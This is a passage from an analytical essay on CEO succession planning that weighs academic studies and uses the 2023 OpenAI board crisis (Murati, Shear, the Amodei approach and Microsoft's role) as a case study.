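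However, the study counts a company as having a plan only if the company credits the plan when it describes the change. Pfizer did this in 2006, when it called replacing its chief executive, Hank McKinnell, a continuation of its succession planning. A company that had a plan but fell into chaos after dismissing its chief executive would be much less likely to mention the plan, and if it didn't, the study would count it as having none. The study may therefore overstate how much planning prevents chaos, because it can leave out cases where a plan failed.

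The definition of a forced departure causes a similar difficulty. The researchers counted a retirement as forced unless the press had reported it at least six months ahead. A company that plans well is likely to announce retirements early, so its retirements are more likely to count as voluntary even if the board applied just as much pressure.

Matching cannot fix either problem, and it adjusts only for differences the researchers could measure. They found that plans were less common where the chief executive had served for a long time or owned a lot of shares, and more common where more directors were independent. A board that can get a plan past a powerful chief executive may well be better at handling a departure in other ways. In the 2018 draft, Cvijanović and colleagues acknowledged that they could not definitively show a causal effect.

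*Roulette* also argues that plans are especially useful after a dismissal, because the next chief executive stays much longer if the company had one. That would be the most relevant result for OpenAI, but it is among the weakest. The statistical model behind it gives each chief executive a separate baseline and accounts for 99.6% of the variation in tenure, which leaves very little from which to estimate the effect of a plan.

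### What compulsory plans might be worth

Celentano and Mello used later data and looked at profits instead of share prices. Their sample has 36,387 company-years (one company observed for one year) from 1998 to 2018, with 1,050 dismissals. They also searched annual filings for key phrases, but did not require the company to credit the plan afterwards. They counted a plan as in place from the year after a company first disclosed it until the next change of chief executive. By that standard, companies had a plan 34% of the time.

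This avoids the main problem with the *Roulette* study but creates another, because a paragraph that contains "succession planning" and "president" might describe a detailed plan or just record that a committee is responsible for it.

Celentano and Mello compared each company's return on assets with its industry's average. In the year of a dismissal, companies without a plan were about 5 percentage points below their industry, and companies with one were about 2 points below. Those without a plan took five years to recover, compared with one year for the others. But much of the gap already existed the year before the dismissal. Between that year and the year of the dismissal, profitability fell by 2.6 points without a plan and 1.7 points with one, so the handover itself accounts for less than a third of the 3-point gap. The rest may be because boards with plans act sooner, or because they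 run healthier companies. Celentano and Mello say these comparisons are "not tests for causality".

To put a value on planning, they built a mathematical model of a board that learns over time how good its chief executive is. Each year the board decides whether to dismiss the chief executive and, if it has no plan, whether to adopt one. Put in words, a company's profitability relative to its industry in a given year is:

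φ × the chief executive's ability + (1 − φ) × last year's profitability − the cost of any change of chief executive + luck

φ is a number between 0 and 1 for how quickly the chief executive's ability shows up in profits. The researchers chose the values that made simulated companies behave most like real ones. They estimate φ at about 0.23, so a good chief executive's ability takes several years to show. Changing the chief executive costs 2.57% of a company's assets, or $55 million for the median company. If the board promotes the insider it has prepared, the plan saves about a third of that, roughly $18 million. The plan also makes the board's first assessment of that insider 25% more accurate.

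Many boards have no succession plan despite the apparent benefits. In Celentano and Mello's model, this is because directors at the median company act as though adopting a plan would cost $84 million, even though it does not reduce the company's profits. Celentano and Mello interpret this as the directors' own reluctance to do extra unpaid work and risk offending a chief executive who takes planning as a sign of distrust. PwC's *The CEO succession planning practices of top-performing boards* (2026) offers some support for this interpretation, reporting that some directors find discussing succession uncomfortable.

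Celentano and Mello then simulated a law requiring every company to have a plan at all times. Shareholder value, which in the model means the present value of future profits, rose by 3.1%. If the law also required boards to promote an insider, the gain fell to 2.7%, because some companies had no good internal candidate. Plans added more value by improving information about successors than by making handovers cheaper.

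The 3.1% comes from a simulation, as no country has tried the law and measured the result. It depends on compulsory plans being as good as voluntary ones, which seems optimistic, since a board that does not want a plan can write a bad one. It also depends on the $84 million hidden cost, which is inferred from the fact that many boards do not plan. But boards might also neglect plans because plans are less useful than they are in the model. If so, both that cost and the benefit of a law would be smaller.

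The two studies seem to disagree about dismissals. Cvijanović and colleagues found that departures were less likely to be forced at companies with plans, but Celentano and Mello state that dismissals are more frequent when a plan is in place. Either is plausible, since a board with a plan may notice trouble early enough to avoid a dismissal, or may dismiss more readily because it knows who would take over.

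However, Celentano and Mello's own counts do not clearly support their statement. They list 304 dismissals with a plan in place, or about 2.5 per 100 company-years with a plan. If all the other dismissals happened without a plan, the rate without one was about 3.1. The 304 may leave out some cases, but for now neither study gives much reason to think that a plan makes a board more or less likely to dismiss its chief executive.

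### The $1.8 billion figure

Consultancies have produced much larger estimates. According to a widely repeated figure from Strategy& (formerly Booz & Company), reported in the Financial Times in 2015, companies forced into a succession each lost about $1.8 billion more than they would have if they had planned it. *CEO Succession Roulette* repeats the figure but qualifies it with "allegedly".

That caution is sensible, because $1.8 billion is about 100 times the $18 million that a plan saves the median company in Celentano and Mello's model. Strategy& may have looked at much bigger companies, and it may have measured losses differently. Boards also tend to force out chief executives when the company is already doing badly. Larcker, Tayan and Watts found a strong association between a falling share price and signs that the chief executive had been pushed out. A struggling company would probably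 have lost much of that money anyway. Firms that sell succession advice also have little reason to prefer a smaller estimate.

### From listed companies to OpenAI

The research gives boards decent reasons to keep an emergency plan. Plans appear to be inexpensive, and companies that have them seem to change chief executives with less disruption, though it is unclear how much of the difference is due to the plans. The studies offer little evidence on whether a plan would have prevented Altman's return to OpenAI.

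Neither study measured whether a dismissal was reversed. They would probably have missed Altman's dismissal from OpenAI, because they track who runs each company from one year to the next, and he was chief executive at both the start and end of 2023. In Celentano and Mello's model, a dismissed chief executive cannot come back, and the company always has someone in charge. The model includes the cost of replacing a chief executive, but not the possibility that staff reject the replacement.

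The studies also cover companies unlike OpenAI. They are listed, and most are not run by a co-founder whom nearly all the staff would threaten to follow out of the company. Half of OpenAI's directors were executives there, and in the *Roulette* study, boards with fewer independent directors were less likely to have a plan. The companies that did have plans are therefore a poor guide to what a plan would have done for OpenAI.

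The closest to useful evidence is a study in which fewer senior executives left after a planned change of chief executive. It counted executives replaced over two years, mostly after uncontested CEO departures, whereas OpenAI lost its president and three senior researchers within hours of removing its chief executive. The study's full-sample result was also only marginally significant.

For an ordinary emergency plan, OpenAI's directors would probably have asked Altman who could run the company if he fell ill, and the obvious answers were Brockman and Murati. Brockman quit at once, and Murati was soon trying to bring Altman back. A plan written for Altman's sudden death could easily have led the directors to choose Murati as interim chief executive, as they did without one.

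## Choosing a successor in advance

OpenAI's directors had a successor when they dismissed Altman. They named Murati interim chief executive in an announcement, reproduced by Newcomer, and said she had been one of the company's leaders for five years and already ran research, product and safety. On paper she was about as good an emergency choice as a board could hope for, but by Sunday she was trying to reverse Altman's dismissal.

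### What Murati had told the directors

Murati had been complaining about Altman for over a year. In a document dated 30 September 2022, which she apparently gave to Altman, she wrote that "constant panic" over projects and people was producing "chaos and churn". She asked him to bring his concerns to her directly rather than let her hear them from others, as Field reports from the trial exhibits.

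Accounts differ on how Murati's complaints reached the board. Isaac (2024), a New York Times reporter, wrote that she approached the directors in the weeks before the dismissal. According to Futurism's *Trial by Fire*, which draws on a book by the journalist Keach Hagey, Sutskever telephoned Toner but, instead of explaining his own doubts, suggested that she talk to Murati. Both may be true. But an executive who takes complaints to the board uninvited is closer to asking for action than one who answers a director's questions, so the directors may have read more into Murati's cooperation than she meant.

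She also supplied much of the evidence. Sutskever testified that most, and possibly all, of the screenshots in his memo came from her, including text messages between Altman and Brockman and her own written review of Altman. She was the only source for an allegation about Altman's time at Y Combinator, the start-up investment firm he used to run. She had heard it from Lightcap, and Sutskever never asked Lightcap about it. According to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, he "fully believed" what she told him and thought he had probably shown her the finished memo.

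The directors therefore had some reason to expect her support. According to a passage from Hagey's book quoted in Reece (2025), they "had banked on Murati calming employees while they searched for a CEO". But Murati later testified that she had not wanted her boss dismissed, despite her bitter complaints about him.

### What she did with the job

The directors approached Murati about a day before the announcement. In *OpenAI #12*, summarising a Wall Street Journal article by Hagey, the blogger thezvi says they asked her to take over without telling her why they had dismissed Altman. They kept their reasons quiet partly to protect her as a source. As thezvi points out, that explains why they told the staff so little, but not why they kept the reasons from Murati herself.

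Murati agreed to serve as interim chief executive, but according to Toner's testimony, she told the directors that she did not want the role unless they could "legitimize" the decision.

The directors also hoped Altman would help. On Friday's call they urged him to support an interim chief executive, and he assured them he would, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Inside OpenAI’s crisis over the future of artificial intelligence*. He changed his mind within hours. A promise from someone who has just been fired without warning is a weak basis for a handover.

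By midday on Sunday, Murati, Lightcap and Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, were among the leaders pressing the board to resign and reinstate Altman (Fortune, 2023). Murati was also planning to rehire both Altman and Brockman, according to *OpenAI names Twitch cofounder Emmett Shear new interim CEO* (Robison, 2023). By that night she considered Altman rehired.

Chief executives can normally hire people without asking the board, and Murati seems to have relied on that power. The directors could have stated in the dismissal document that only the board could re-employ anyone it had dismissed. That might have started the argument with her on Thursday, before anything was public and while the directors could still have chosen someone else, though it would not have changed her mind about Altman.

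The 78 messages between Murati and Altman show that she was hardly acting as the board's representative. Altman told her that D'Angelo was looking for an arrangement the other directors would accept, and that he and Nadella had told D'Angelo it would not work and they should prepare a "plan b". When he asked whether the news from the board was good or bad, she answered, "Directionally very bad." He offered to walk away if that would help and asked to join the meeting, but she told him the directors did not want him there. She then told him they were about to appoint Shear, whom she called a "rando twitch guy".

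Field puts this part of the exchange at about 2:30 on Monday morning. That cannot be San Francisco time, because Shear had announced at 1am there that he had taken the job. If the exhibit uses Coordinated Universal Time, Murati was writing at about 6:30 on Sunday evening in San Francisco. Altman would then have known about Shear a couple of hours before the press did, and his allies would have had most of the night to respond.

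On Sunday the directors also issued a statement standing by their decision. Murati appears to have meant this statement when she texted Nadella that she was "not putting [her] name on this". Early on Monday she told Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, that the directors were close to resigning because Sutskever had "signed our petition", the employee letter that listed her name first. Later that morning she asked Nadella for a public statement of support for the team, saying it was very important not to lose researchers to "Demis or Elon" (Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk).

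### Toner's criticism and Murati's account

Toner testified that Murati had been "strikingly unsupportive" and "remarkably passive" after the dismissal. In Toner's view, Murati was waiting to see how events would turn out and did not understand, "either willfully or not", that she had a central part to play in making the decision legitimate.

Much of the company reported to Murati, and the staff's letter listed replacing her among the board's offences, so the staff evidently cared who was in charge and were content for it to be her. If she had told them on Friday that she supported the decision to remove the chief executive, at least some of them would have waited to hear more.

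Toner's other complaint is weaker. She said Murati seemed "totally uninterested" in telling her team that her conversations with the directors had been a significant factor in the dismissal. But by Hagey's account, the directors felt unable to reveal this themselves. They had little reason to expect Murati to volunteer something they were keeping secret for her sake, unless they had told her they wanted her to.

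Murati testified that her concerns were "completely management related" and that she stood by them. She had wanted Altman to lead clearly and stop undermining her. According to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026), she also said she had wanted him to stay as chief executive and had pressed the directors for a fuller justification. She thought OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". The message she wrote to Nadella at the time about losing researchers supports this part of her account.

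She did not soften her opinion of Altman to make her conduct look better. Robertson and colleagues recorded her testimony that the problems continued after he came back, including slow decisions and his habit of telling people what they wanted to hear. By the time of the trial she was running a competing company, so she had little to lose by criticising him. Still, she could have explained her support for his return more easily by saying that she had misjudged him.

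Her decision to accept the post is the hardest one for her to explain. If she thought the dismissal was wrong, she could have refused on Thursday and warned the directors that the staff would revolt. She may have thought that, since the directors had already decided, somebody who knew the company had to run it. But by accepting, she allowed them to go ahead believing they had a successor.

Each side's need for the other to "legitimize" the decision probably explains more than either woman's character does. Murati wanted the directors to justify the decision before she would endorse it, but they did not want to explain themselves in public and were relying on her endorsement to reassure the staff. They could have discovered this in one frank conversation before anyone signed anything.

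By Sunday the directors had finally explained their decision to her. "They've walked me through all the reasons," she texted Altman, but she still hoped Nadella could undo it. So not knowing the board's reasons cannot have been the only thing that kept her from supporting the directors. Hearing those reasons a week earlier, with time to argue, might have made her more supportive, or it might have shown the directors that they needed someone else.

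### Shear's two days

Shear heard from the board on Sunday. He had left Twitch earlier that year after the birth of his son and was, in his words, "happily avoiding full time employment". He consulted his family, thought about it for a few hours and accepted. He spent the rest of the day talking to the directors, some employees and a few major partners.

At 1am on Monday, his first night as the board's new chief executive, Shear published a plan for his first 30 days (Shear, 2023). He would hire an independent investigator to report on the events leading up to his appointment, interview staff, partners, investors and customers, and rebuild the management team after the resignations. Depending on what he learned, he might push for "significant governance changes". He also criticised the board, writing that the process and communications around Altman's removal had been "handled very badly".

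Shear's statement was sensible, and angry staff might not have listened to any other kind, but it gave them no reason to think the dismissal was right. He said he had checked the directors' reasoning before accepting the job and that it did not involve any specific disagreement about safety, but he did not say what their reasons were.

The DeepLearning.AI article *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In* reports that he threatened to resign unless the directors provided evidence of Altman's wrongdoing. This is consistent with his earlier statement if the directors had told him their reasons on Sunday without showing him any proof. They had Sutskever's 52 pages, but most of the screenshots came from Murati, and their wish to protect her may again have kept them from sharing the pages.

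On Shear's first working day, before he could carry out his plan, nearly all the staff signed the letter demanding Altman's return. It is hard to tell how much of this was about Shear. Altman and Murati had discussed sending the letter while Shear's appointment was still being settled, so the staff would probably have written a similar letter whoever got the job. His appointment did give them another grievance, because the board had now changed the chief executive twice in three days.

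Fortune (2023) reported that when the directors agreed to take Altman back, Shear wrote that he was "deeply pleased" after about 72 hours of intense work. But the deal came about 45 hours after he announced that he was taking the job. He said the outcome best combined safety with fairness to everybody involved. Shear had come to rescue OpenAI, and he was willing to do it by giving up the job and reversing Altman's removal.

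### The approach to Anthropic

Before choosing Shear, the directors considered Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI’s Board Approached Anthropic About Merger* that, according to a person with direct knowledge, the board raised a merger with Amodei as part of an effort to persuade him to replace Altman. Amodei quickly turned down the job because of his position at Anthropic.

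Sutskever testified that he did not know whether Toner or Anthropic had initiated contact. He recalled that on the call that followed, Amodei and his sister Daniela, another Anthropic leader, were excited about a merger but raised practical obstacles, which he could not specify. He said that the other directors were "a lot more supportive" than he was, and that Toner seemed to him the most supportive.

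After the transcript came out, Toner called that part of his testimony false in a post quoted by the Marketing AI Institute. She said she had not made the call happen and disagreed with his recollection of the other directors' views. In her recorded testimony, she confirmed that the board had discussed a merger and making Amodei chief executive. She thought it "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options", according to the trial log by Robertson and colleagues.

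Toner is the better witness on who arranged the call, since she would know whether she had done so and Sutskever admitted that he did not know. The two remember differently how much the directors liked the idea of a merger. That difference may be smaller than it seems, because a director who asks serious questions about a merger can look like a supporter to a colleague who hates the idea.

Unlike Shear, Amodei had experience running a company that builds large AI models. He had also held a senior role at OpenAI until 2020 (Drew, *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition*). That background would not necessarily have helped him with the staff. In his memo, Sutskever described an earlier dispute in which Amodei had wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired. Employees who were preparing to leave with Brockman were unlikely to welcome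 Amodei.

The directors' timing was worse than their choice of person. They approached a rival's chief executive about the permanent job a day or two after creating the vacancy. If they had asked him a month earlier, he would probably have given the same answer, but they would have known it before they acted.

### Consent and commitment

When a chief executive dies, it is usually enough for the chosen successor to have agreed to take the job. After a contested dismissal, the successor also needs to be prepared to keep the job and defend the board's decision while colleagues, investors and the former chief executive are all demanding that the board reverse it.

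| | Murati | Shear | Amodei |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed to serve | Yes, with a condition | Yes, within hours | No |
| Knew the reasons | Supplied many, but reportedly did not hear the board's case beforehand | Heard them, then wanted evidence | Unclear |
| Endorsed the dismissal in public | No | No | Never in post |
| Had standing with staff | Yes | Little | Doubtful |
| Held on under pressure | No | No | Never in post |

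If the directors had named Shear on the Friday, they would have made one appointment that week instead of two, and the staff could not have complained that the board had replaced Murati after two days. Murati would have remained chief technology officer, without a chief executive's power to rehire anyone. Shear could have spent part of that autumn reading the evidence. The directors would then have learned whether their case could persuade an intelligent outsider with no stake in the quarrel, and if it could not, they had little hope of persuading 770 employees.

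But Shear would still have been a stranger to those employees on Friday afternoon. Brockman and the three researchers would presumably still have resigned, and the share sale would still have been in doubt. Murati would still have wanted Altman back and would have kept most of her influence. Naming Shear earlier would have removed some of the confusion, but it would not have given many people a reason to follow him.

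Suppose Murati had defended the decision, telling staff on Friday that she had raised serious concerns about Altman and that the directors were right to act on them. This would have mattered much more, because staff would have heard a reason from someone they knew, and anyone waiting to see what colleagues did would have seen the most senior remaining executive stay. In the earlier example of 770 employees, the letter stalls if 30 of the 100 most determined signers hesitate, and a statement from Murati could plausibly have made that many hesitate. If several hundred people were going to sign regardless, her statement would have split the company without saving the removal. Some of Altman's supporters would also have turned on her.

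The problem with this second scenario is that Murati did not think Altman should go. With better planning, the directors could have learned that she would not defend the decision, and then they could have looked for another successor, tried to win her over or waited.

Staying power is harder to judge. If Shear had refused to give up the post, he could have started his investigation, and a credible promise of a report within a month might have given undecided employees a reason to wait. But he would have been risking the company if they took the jobs Microsoft was offering instead. A successor who stays while the researchers leave has little left to run. A board needs someone who will stay long enough to find out whether the threat to leave is real, and whom enough of the staff will tolerate in the meantime.

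Directors can test for some of this in advance. They can show a candidate the evidence and ask whether it justifies dismissal. They can ask the candidate to draft a first message to staff and see whether it contains an endorsement of the dismissal or only a promise to keep things running. They can also ask what the candidate would do if half the company threatened to resign, and what would make the candidate quit. Murati's condition would have worked as a test if directors had asked what she would count as legitimising the decision.

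Sutskever's conduct shows the limits of such questions. In early November, a board might have thought him an ideal successor because he was a co-founder and had written the case against Altman, but he changed sides within days of Altman's removal. People do not always know how they will behave when their colleagues are pleading with them and the company seems to be collapsing. A reserve candidate would help a little, but less than after a chief executive's death, because both candidates would face the same pressure.

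### Interim or permanent, insider or outsider

The second line of Friday's announcement said that a search for a permanent successor was under way. The directors were being honest, but they were also telling staff that Murati would not be in charge for long. Employees therefore had no reason to adjust to her leadership, and Altman's supporters could present his return as one possible outcome of an unfinished process.

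OpenAI was not unusual in this, judging by the departures that Larcker, Tayan and Watts examined. Planning seems to make interim appointments rarer. In the matched comparison by Cvijanović and colleagues, the difference was roughly two fifths of the average rate.

This does not show that interim chief executives cause trouble, because boards tend to appoint them when they are unprepared, and an unprepared board is likely to have a bad year anyway. After a contested dismissal, a permanent appointment removes the vacancy the former chief executive is campaigning to fill, but it also makes a poor choice much harder to correct. A permanent contract for Shear or Murati would have raised their pay without solving the directors' problem.

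Celentano and Mello's model suggests that promoting an insider whom the board has prepared is usually cheaper than hiring an outsider, if a good internal candidate exists.

Choosing between an insider and an outsider is harder when the dismissal is contested. The insider's main advantages are knowing the business and having the staff's trust, and OpenAI badly needed both the weekend after its board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023. But the insider has usually worked for years beside the person the board is removing, has friends among the staff threatening to leave, and may own shares whose value depends on those staff staying. Outsiders avoid most of these conflicts, but almost nobody at the company owes them any loyalty. Research on listed companies cannot settle which handicap is worse.

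A board could compromise by appointing an outsider as chief executive with a respected insider publicly supporting them. OpenAI's directors came close to this by accident on Sunday night, when Shear was chief executive and Murati was still at the company. It failed because Murati was working against it. The directors would still have needed a commitment from her, though a smaller one than agreeing to take the top job herself.

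### The successor as a rival

Naming a successor early also puts the successor at risk. A chief executive who learns that the board has picked a replacement may treat that person as a rival and take away their projects, hire someone above them or leave them out of meetings until they quit.

The allegations about Altman include something similar. According to thezvi's summary of Hagey's article, after Murati gave Altman critical feedback, he brought the head of human resources to their one-to-one meetings until Murati said she would not take the feedback to the board. Sutskever's memo had a section on "subtle retaliation" against her. This is one side's account, and Sutskever relied on Murati's version without speaking to Diane Yoon, who had attended the meetings. But if it is even roughly accurate, a chief executive who responded that way to criticism would have had far more reason to sideline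 a designated replacement.

The objection is not very strong for an ordinary emergency plan. Someone has to be able to step in if the chief executive falls ill, and the board learns something useful if the chief executive resents the idea. Directors can also require their own approval before anyone dismisses or demotes the named successor, although the chief executive could still make that person's work difficult.

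The objection is serious for a removal plan, and the best answer is probably to choose two successors. The first would take over if the chief executive died or fell ill, and the chief executive would know who it is. The second would take over after a dismissal, and only the independent directors and the candidate would know of the choice. The same person can fill both roles, but only if the directors have separately asked them about taking over after a dismissal.

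An outsider is safest from retaliation because the chief executive has no power over someone who works elsewhere. An independent director is also safe, knows the reasons for the removal and has voted for it. But OpenAI's independent directors were poorly placed to step in, because D'Angelo was already running Quora and the staff wanted all three of them gone after Altman was fired. Insiders are the most exposed to retaliation, but the staff are most likely to follow them. A board that wants an insider has to approach them late enough to limit the risk but early enough to get a considered answer, and Murati had only about a day to consider hers.

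## Telling partners before the announcement

The directors gave Murati about a day to prepare for Altman's removal but gave Microsoft only minutes. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor, supplied its computing power and sold products built on its models, so Microsoft's reaction would help staff and customers judge whether the removal would last.

A board can give a partner such as Microsoft notice of a decision it has already made, or consult the partner while it can still change its mind. A partner with a veto can stop the decision. The board gives up no authority by giving notice, but if it consults a partner and then ignores the advice, the partner may be angrier than if the board had simply announced its decision.

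Nadella said on the podcast On With Kara Swisher (2023) that OpenAI should "at the very least" have consulted him. The directors had grounds for not doing so. McCauley testified that she had understood OpenAI to be "structured to resist pressure from investors", as Piedmont Exedra reported from the trial. But the directors could have told Microsoft after making the decision and before announcing it, which would have given notice without letting an investor influence the decision.

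### What Microsoft knew, and when

Microsoft had about a minute's warning before the public announcement, according to early accounts, but court records suggest it had slightly more. GeekWire, a technology news site, examined more than 200 documents from Musk's lawsuit and reported that Murati called Nadella and Scott 10 to 15 minutes before the directors told Altman. Scott wrote to colleagues that weekend that Murati "sounded like she had been run over by a truck".

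Nadella's testimony in May 2026 seems to contradict this. He told the jury that he had no prior knowledge of the dismissal, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. Windows Central reported that he learned of it after the fact, when someone pulled him out of a meeting. But the directors had signed the dismissal on Thursday, so a call on Friday could have come after the decision and before the announcement. Either way, Microsoft had well under an hour's notice.

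Nadella also objected that a director should have called him. Microsoft instead heard the news from an executive who had not wanted Altman dismissed and was audibly shaken. Nadella had always dealt with Altman and the other managers, and D'Angelo was the only director he knew. Even a short call from D'Angelo would have made a better impression. Toner confirmed in her deposition that the directors had no input from Microsoft or any other investor or customer (Field and Lopatto, 2026).

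### From backing Murati to hiring Altman

Microsoft's first public response helped the board. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said on Friday that Microsoft had a long-term agreement with OpenAI and remained committed to the partnership "and to Mira and the team" (*A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella*, 2023).

Satya Nadella was mainly trying to reassure customers when he told Kara Swisher on Monday that they need not worry even if OpenAI "disappeared tomorrow", because Microsoft had the people, computers, data and legal rights to continue the work. At the trial he acknowledged that Microsoft had been "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI", according to GeekWire. Both statements can be true because Microsoft had rights to the technology but could not easily replace the people who made it.

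Nadella also asked the directors for their reasons. He testified that the public statement about Altman's lack of candour "just didn't sort of suffice", and he wanted to know about the incidents behind it. The American Bazaar reported that Microsoft's first concern was whether the board had found something like fraud, financial misconduct or a security risk. Nadella said he never got a clear answer, and he came to suspect jealousy and poor communication.

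McCauley remembered a conversation in which Nadella "wanted to restore things to as they had been", while Nadella testified that he never demanded Altman's reinstatement. Slashdot's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Testifies In OpenAI Trial*, quoting CNBC, includes both accounts. The accounts are compatible if Nadella expressed a preference without insisting on it. He similarly told Swisher that over the weekend he had supported Murati but had also said Microsoft would be happy for Altman to come back.

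Microsoft was meanwhile preparing for OpenAI's staff to leave. At 7:42 on Saturday morning, Nadella texted Altman that he had "one idea". At 8:25 that evening, he sent Altman a message from Brad Smith, Microsoft's president and top lawyer. Smith's team had done the legal work for a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., and could file the papers when the state office opened on Monday. Microsoft estimated that absorbing OpenAI's team would cost about $25 billion, including matching employees' pay and the shares they had not yet earned. This was nearly twice the $13 billion Microsoft had invested in OpenAI, and averaged about $32 million for each of 770 employees.

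Microsoft had its plan ready on Saturday evening, before the board first contacted Shear on Sunday. Shear's appointment may have prompted Nadella to announce on Sunday night that Altman and Brockman were joining Microsoft, but it cannot have given him the idea of hiring them.

Nadella said he made the offer because he wanted to "hang on to the band" and feared that Altman and Brockman would start a new company or join Google or Musk's xAI. *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reports that he also said he wanted to help the board "get control of their own employees". That reason is hard to believe, because a board has less control over employees who can all get jobs elsewhere. Microsoft was also a defendant in the case, accused of helping OpenAI's leaders betray the charity, so Nadella had good reason to present himself as the board's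 helper. His fear of losing the team to competitors is a less flattering explanation, and it fits the messages much better.

### How the offer made leaving cheaper

Before Sunday night, employees who wanted to follow Altman would have had to join a start-up that barely existed or apply to a rival on their own. Nadella told Swisher that Microsoft would "have a place for all AI talent", so employees could now expect to keep their colleagues too. Microsoft also had rights to OpenAI's technology, so they might even have continued the same projects, which Salesforce could not offer even though it could match their salaries.

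Suppose an engineer has unearned shares that will be worth $1 million if most of her colleagues stay and nothing if most of them leave. A rival offers her shares worth $300,000 to join. She gains by leaving only if she thinks the chance of a mass departure is above 70%, because at 70% the expected value of staying is also $300,000.

Now suppose a large company promises to match everybody's shares, and she thinks there is a 70% chance it will keep its promise. Leaving is then worth $700,000 to her on average, so she gains by leaving if p is above 30%.

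An offer to the whole staff lowers that cut-off for everyone at once. Each employee also knows that her colleagues have the same offer, so she will think a mass departure more likely, and a smaller risk of one will now be enough to make her leave. In the threshold model, people who were waiting for half the company to move might now wait for only a tenth.

The example leaves out how reluctant some employees were to work for Microsoft, but the directors had to decide without knowing how many would move there. Toner testified that Microsoft's involvement "significantly increased the credibility of employees' threats" and gave Altman more leverage. She said it "changed the calculus" for the directors about how best to pursue the nonprofit's mission.

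The sequence of events supports Toner's account, although she has an obvious reason to attribute the directors' retreat to outside pressure. The directors rejected Altman's return on Sunday, before the offer was public, and accepted it on Tuesday. But the employee letter and Sutskever's change of sides also came between those decisions, so the offer was probably one cause among several. Sutskever called his reversal "a Hail Mary" in testimony, according to Piedmont Exedra.

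### The other investors and the new directors

OpenAI's other investors had also heard nothing in advance. *After being blindsided by Sam Altman firing* (Jones, 2023) reported that they pressed for Altman's reinstatement and considered suing the directors. Jones noted that the board was not technically required to notify them, and OpenAI's charter put its duty to humanity first, so a lawsuit might well have failed. But the directors had turned the investors against them when they needed the investors' help to reassure staff about the share sale.

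By Tuesday Microsoft's executives were discussing with Altman who should replace the directors. GeekWire published their texts with most of the names restored. In them, Scott gave a "strong, strong no" to Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business. Nadella testified that he objected to Greene and to Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director, because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. He suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former chief executive of the Gates Foundation, who joined OpenAI's board the following March.

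Nadella said that Altman and other OpenAI insiders had asked for his opinion and that the board could have ignored it. Asked what Microsoft could have done in that case, he answered, "None." The American Bazaar reported that Microsoft suggested 13 or 14 people and that OpenAI initially chose none of them, while Summers got a seat even though Smith had called him "too risky". Still, although the old directors had not consulted Microsoft about dismissing Altman, he asked its executives whether they could "live with it" when he put forward the final three names for the new directors.

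### Would earlier notice have helped?

Microsoft's Friday statement is the best evidence that telling the company earlier might have helped. Nadella publicly supported Murati despite having almost no warning and no real explanation, and on Monday he told Swisher that he had been comfortable working with OpenAI under its existing board. A director who called him beforehand could have explained the case against Altman and asked Microsoft to promise customers and staff that OpenAI would keep its computing power. The director could also have asked Microsoft not to recruit OpenAI's employees for a few weeks. If Nadella had agreed, the employees' alternatives would have been an unfunded start-up or separate offers from rivals, and many more of them might have waited.

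However, Nadella was much closer to Altman than to the board. He and Altman had worked together for more than four years, and he credited Altman with twice choosing Microsoft as a partner. Less than a day after the dismissal, he was texting Altman ideas. If the directors had told Nadella earlier, he might have called Altman immediately, and the two could have started organising investors and staff before the board announced anything.

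Microsoft had a commercial interest in keeping OpenAI's team together, and on Friday Murati might still have managed that. But Scott wrote that weekend that a "whole horde" of employees had contacted Altman and Brockman to say they would resign. From then on, Microsoft had a strong reason to support Altman, whatever it thought of the board's case. Microsoft seems to have followed the staff's lead at first, then made their threat to resign much stronger by offering them jobs.

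A promise not to hire is therefore the hardest thing to get. Nadella testified that the worst outcome would have been for OpenAI's people to go to Microsoft's competitors, and a promise from Microsoft would not have stopped Google or xAI from hiring them. He might have agreed to a short pause on recruiting the general staff while keeping the right to hire anyone who had already resigned. By Friday night, Brockman and three senior researchers had done so.

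Lack of time also doesn't explain why Nadella never got the directors' reasons. They could have told him over the weekend, when he was asking, and they already had Sutskever's 52-page memo. They apparently held back partly to protect Murati as a source. If they had called him a week early and told him only that Altman had not been candid, he would have had time to look for a better explanation, and Altman would have been the obvious person to ask. Early notice would probably have done the board little good unless it included the reasons. In that case, it might have kept Microsoft neutral for a few days, possibly long enough to prevent the job offer.

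### An hour, a day or a week

The longer the notice, the more the board can arrange with its partner, and the more the partner can do to stop the removal.

| Notice | What the board could arrange | What Microsoft could do to resist |
|---|---|---|
| One hour | A director's explanation, an introduction to the successor and an agreed message to customers | Warn Altman, but little else |
| One day | A look at the evidence and perhaps a short pause on hiring | Prepare jobs for the staff and rally other investors |
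| One week | Written terms on computing power and hiring | Lobby each director while Altman still runs the company |

In an hour, D'Angelo could have called Nadella, gone through the main incidents and answered questions. Microsoft would not have had time to check what he said, but Nadella could have told his colleagues more than was in the public statement.

Giving a day's notice is riskier. Microsoft had the papers for its subsidiary ready about 32 hours after the directors dismissed Altman, so with that much warning it could have done most of the work before the announcement. Nadella could also have spoken to Murati, whom he had known for a long time, and they might have urged the directors to stop. The directors would not have welcomed this, but they would have learned before the announcement that neither Altman's successor nor OpenAI's biggest partner was ready to defend the decision.

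With a week's notice, Microsoft would in practice have taken part in the decision, because a company with $13 billion at stake would probably have tried to influence it. The directors needed all four of their votes, and Sutskever changed sides three days after the announcement, once people started pleading with him. If Nadella and Altman had reached him before he signed, the dismissal might never have happened. Longer notice also makes a leak more likely.

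In 2023, an OpenAI director should probably have told Microsoft a few hours before the announcement, once all four directors had signed the dismissal. A director could still have had second thoughts after signing, but Altman's allies could no longer have blocked the dismissal by persuading just one of the four to withhold a vote. The directors would have needed more time only if they wanted new promises from Microsoft, and they could have negotiated those long before.

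### What a contract could settle beforehand

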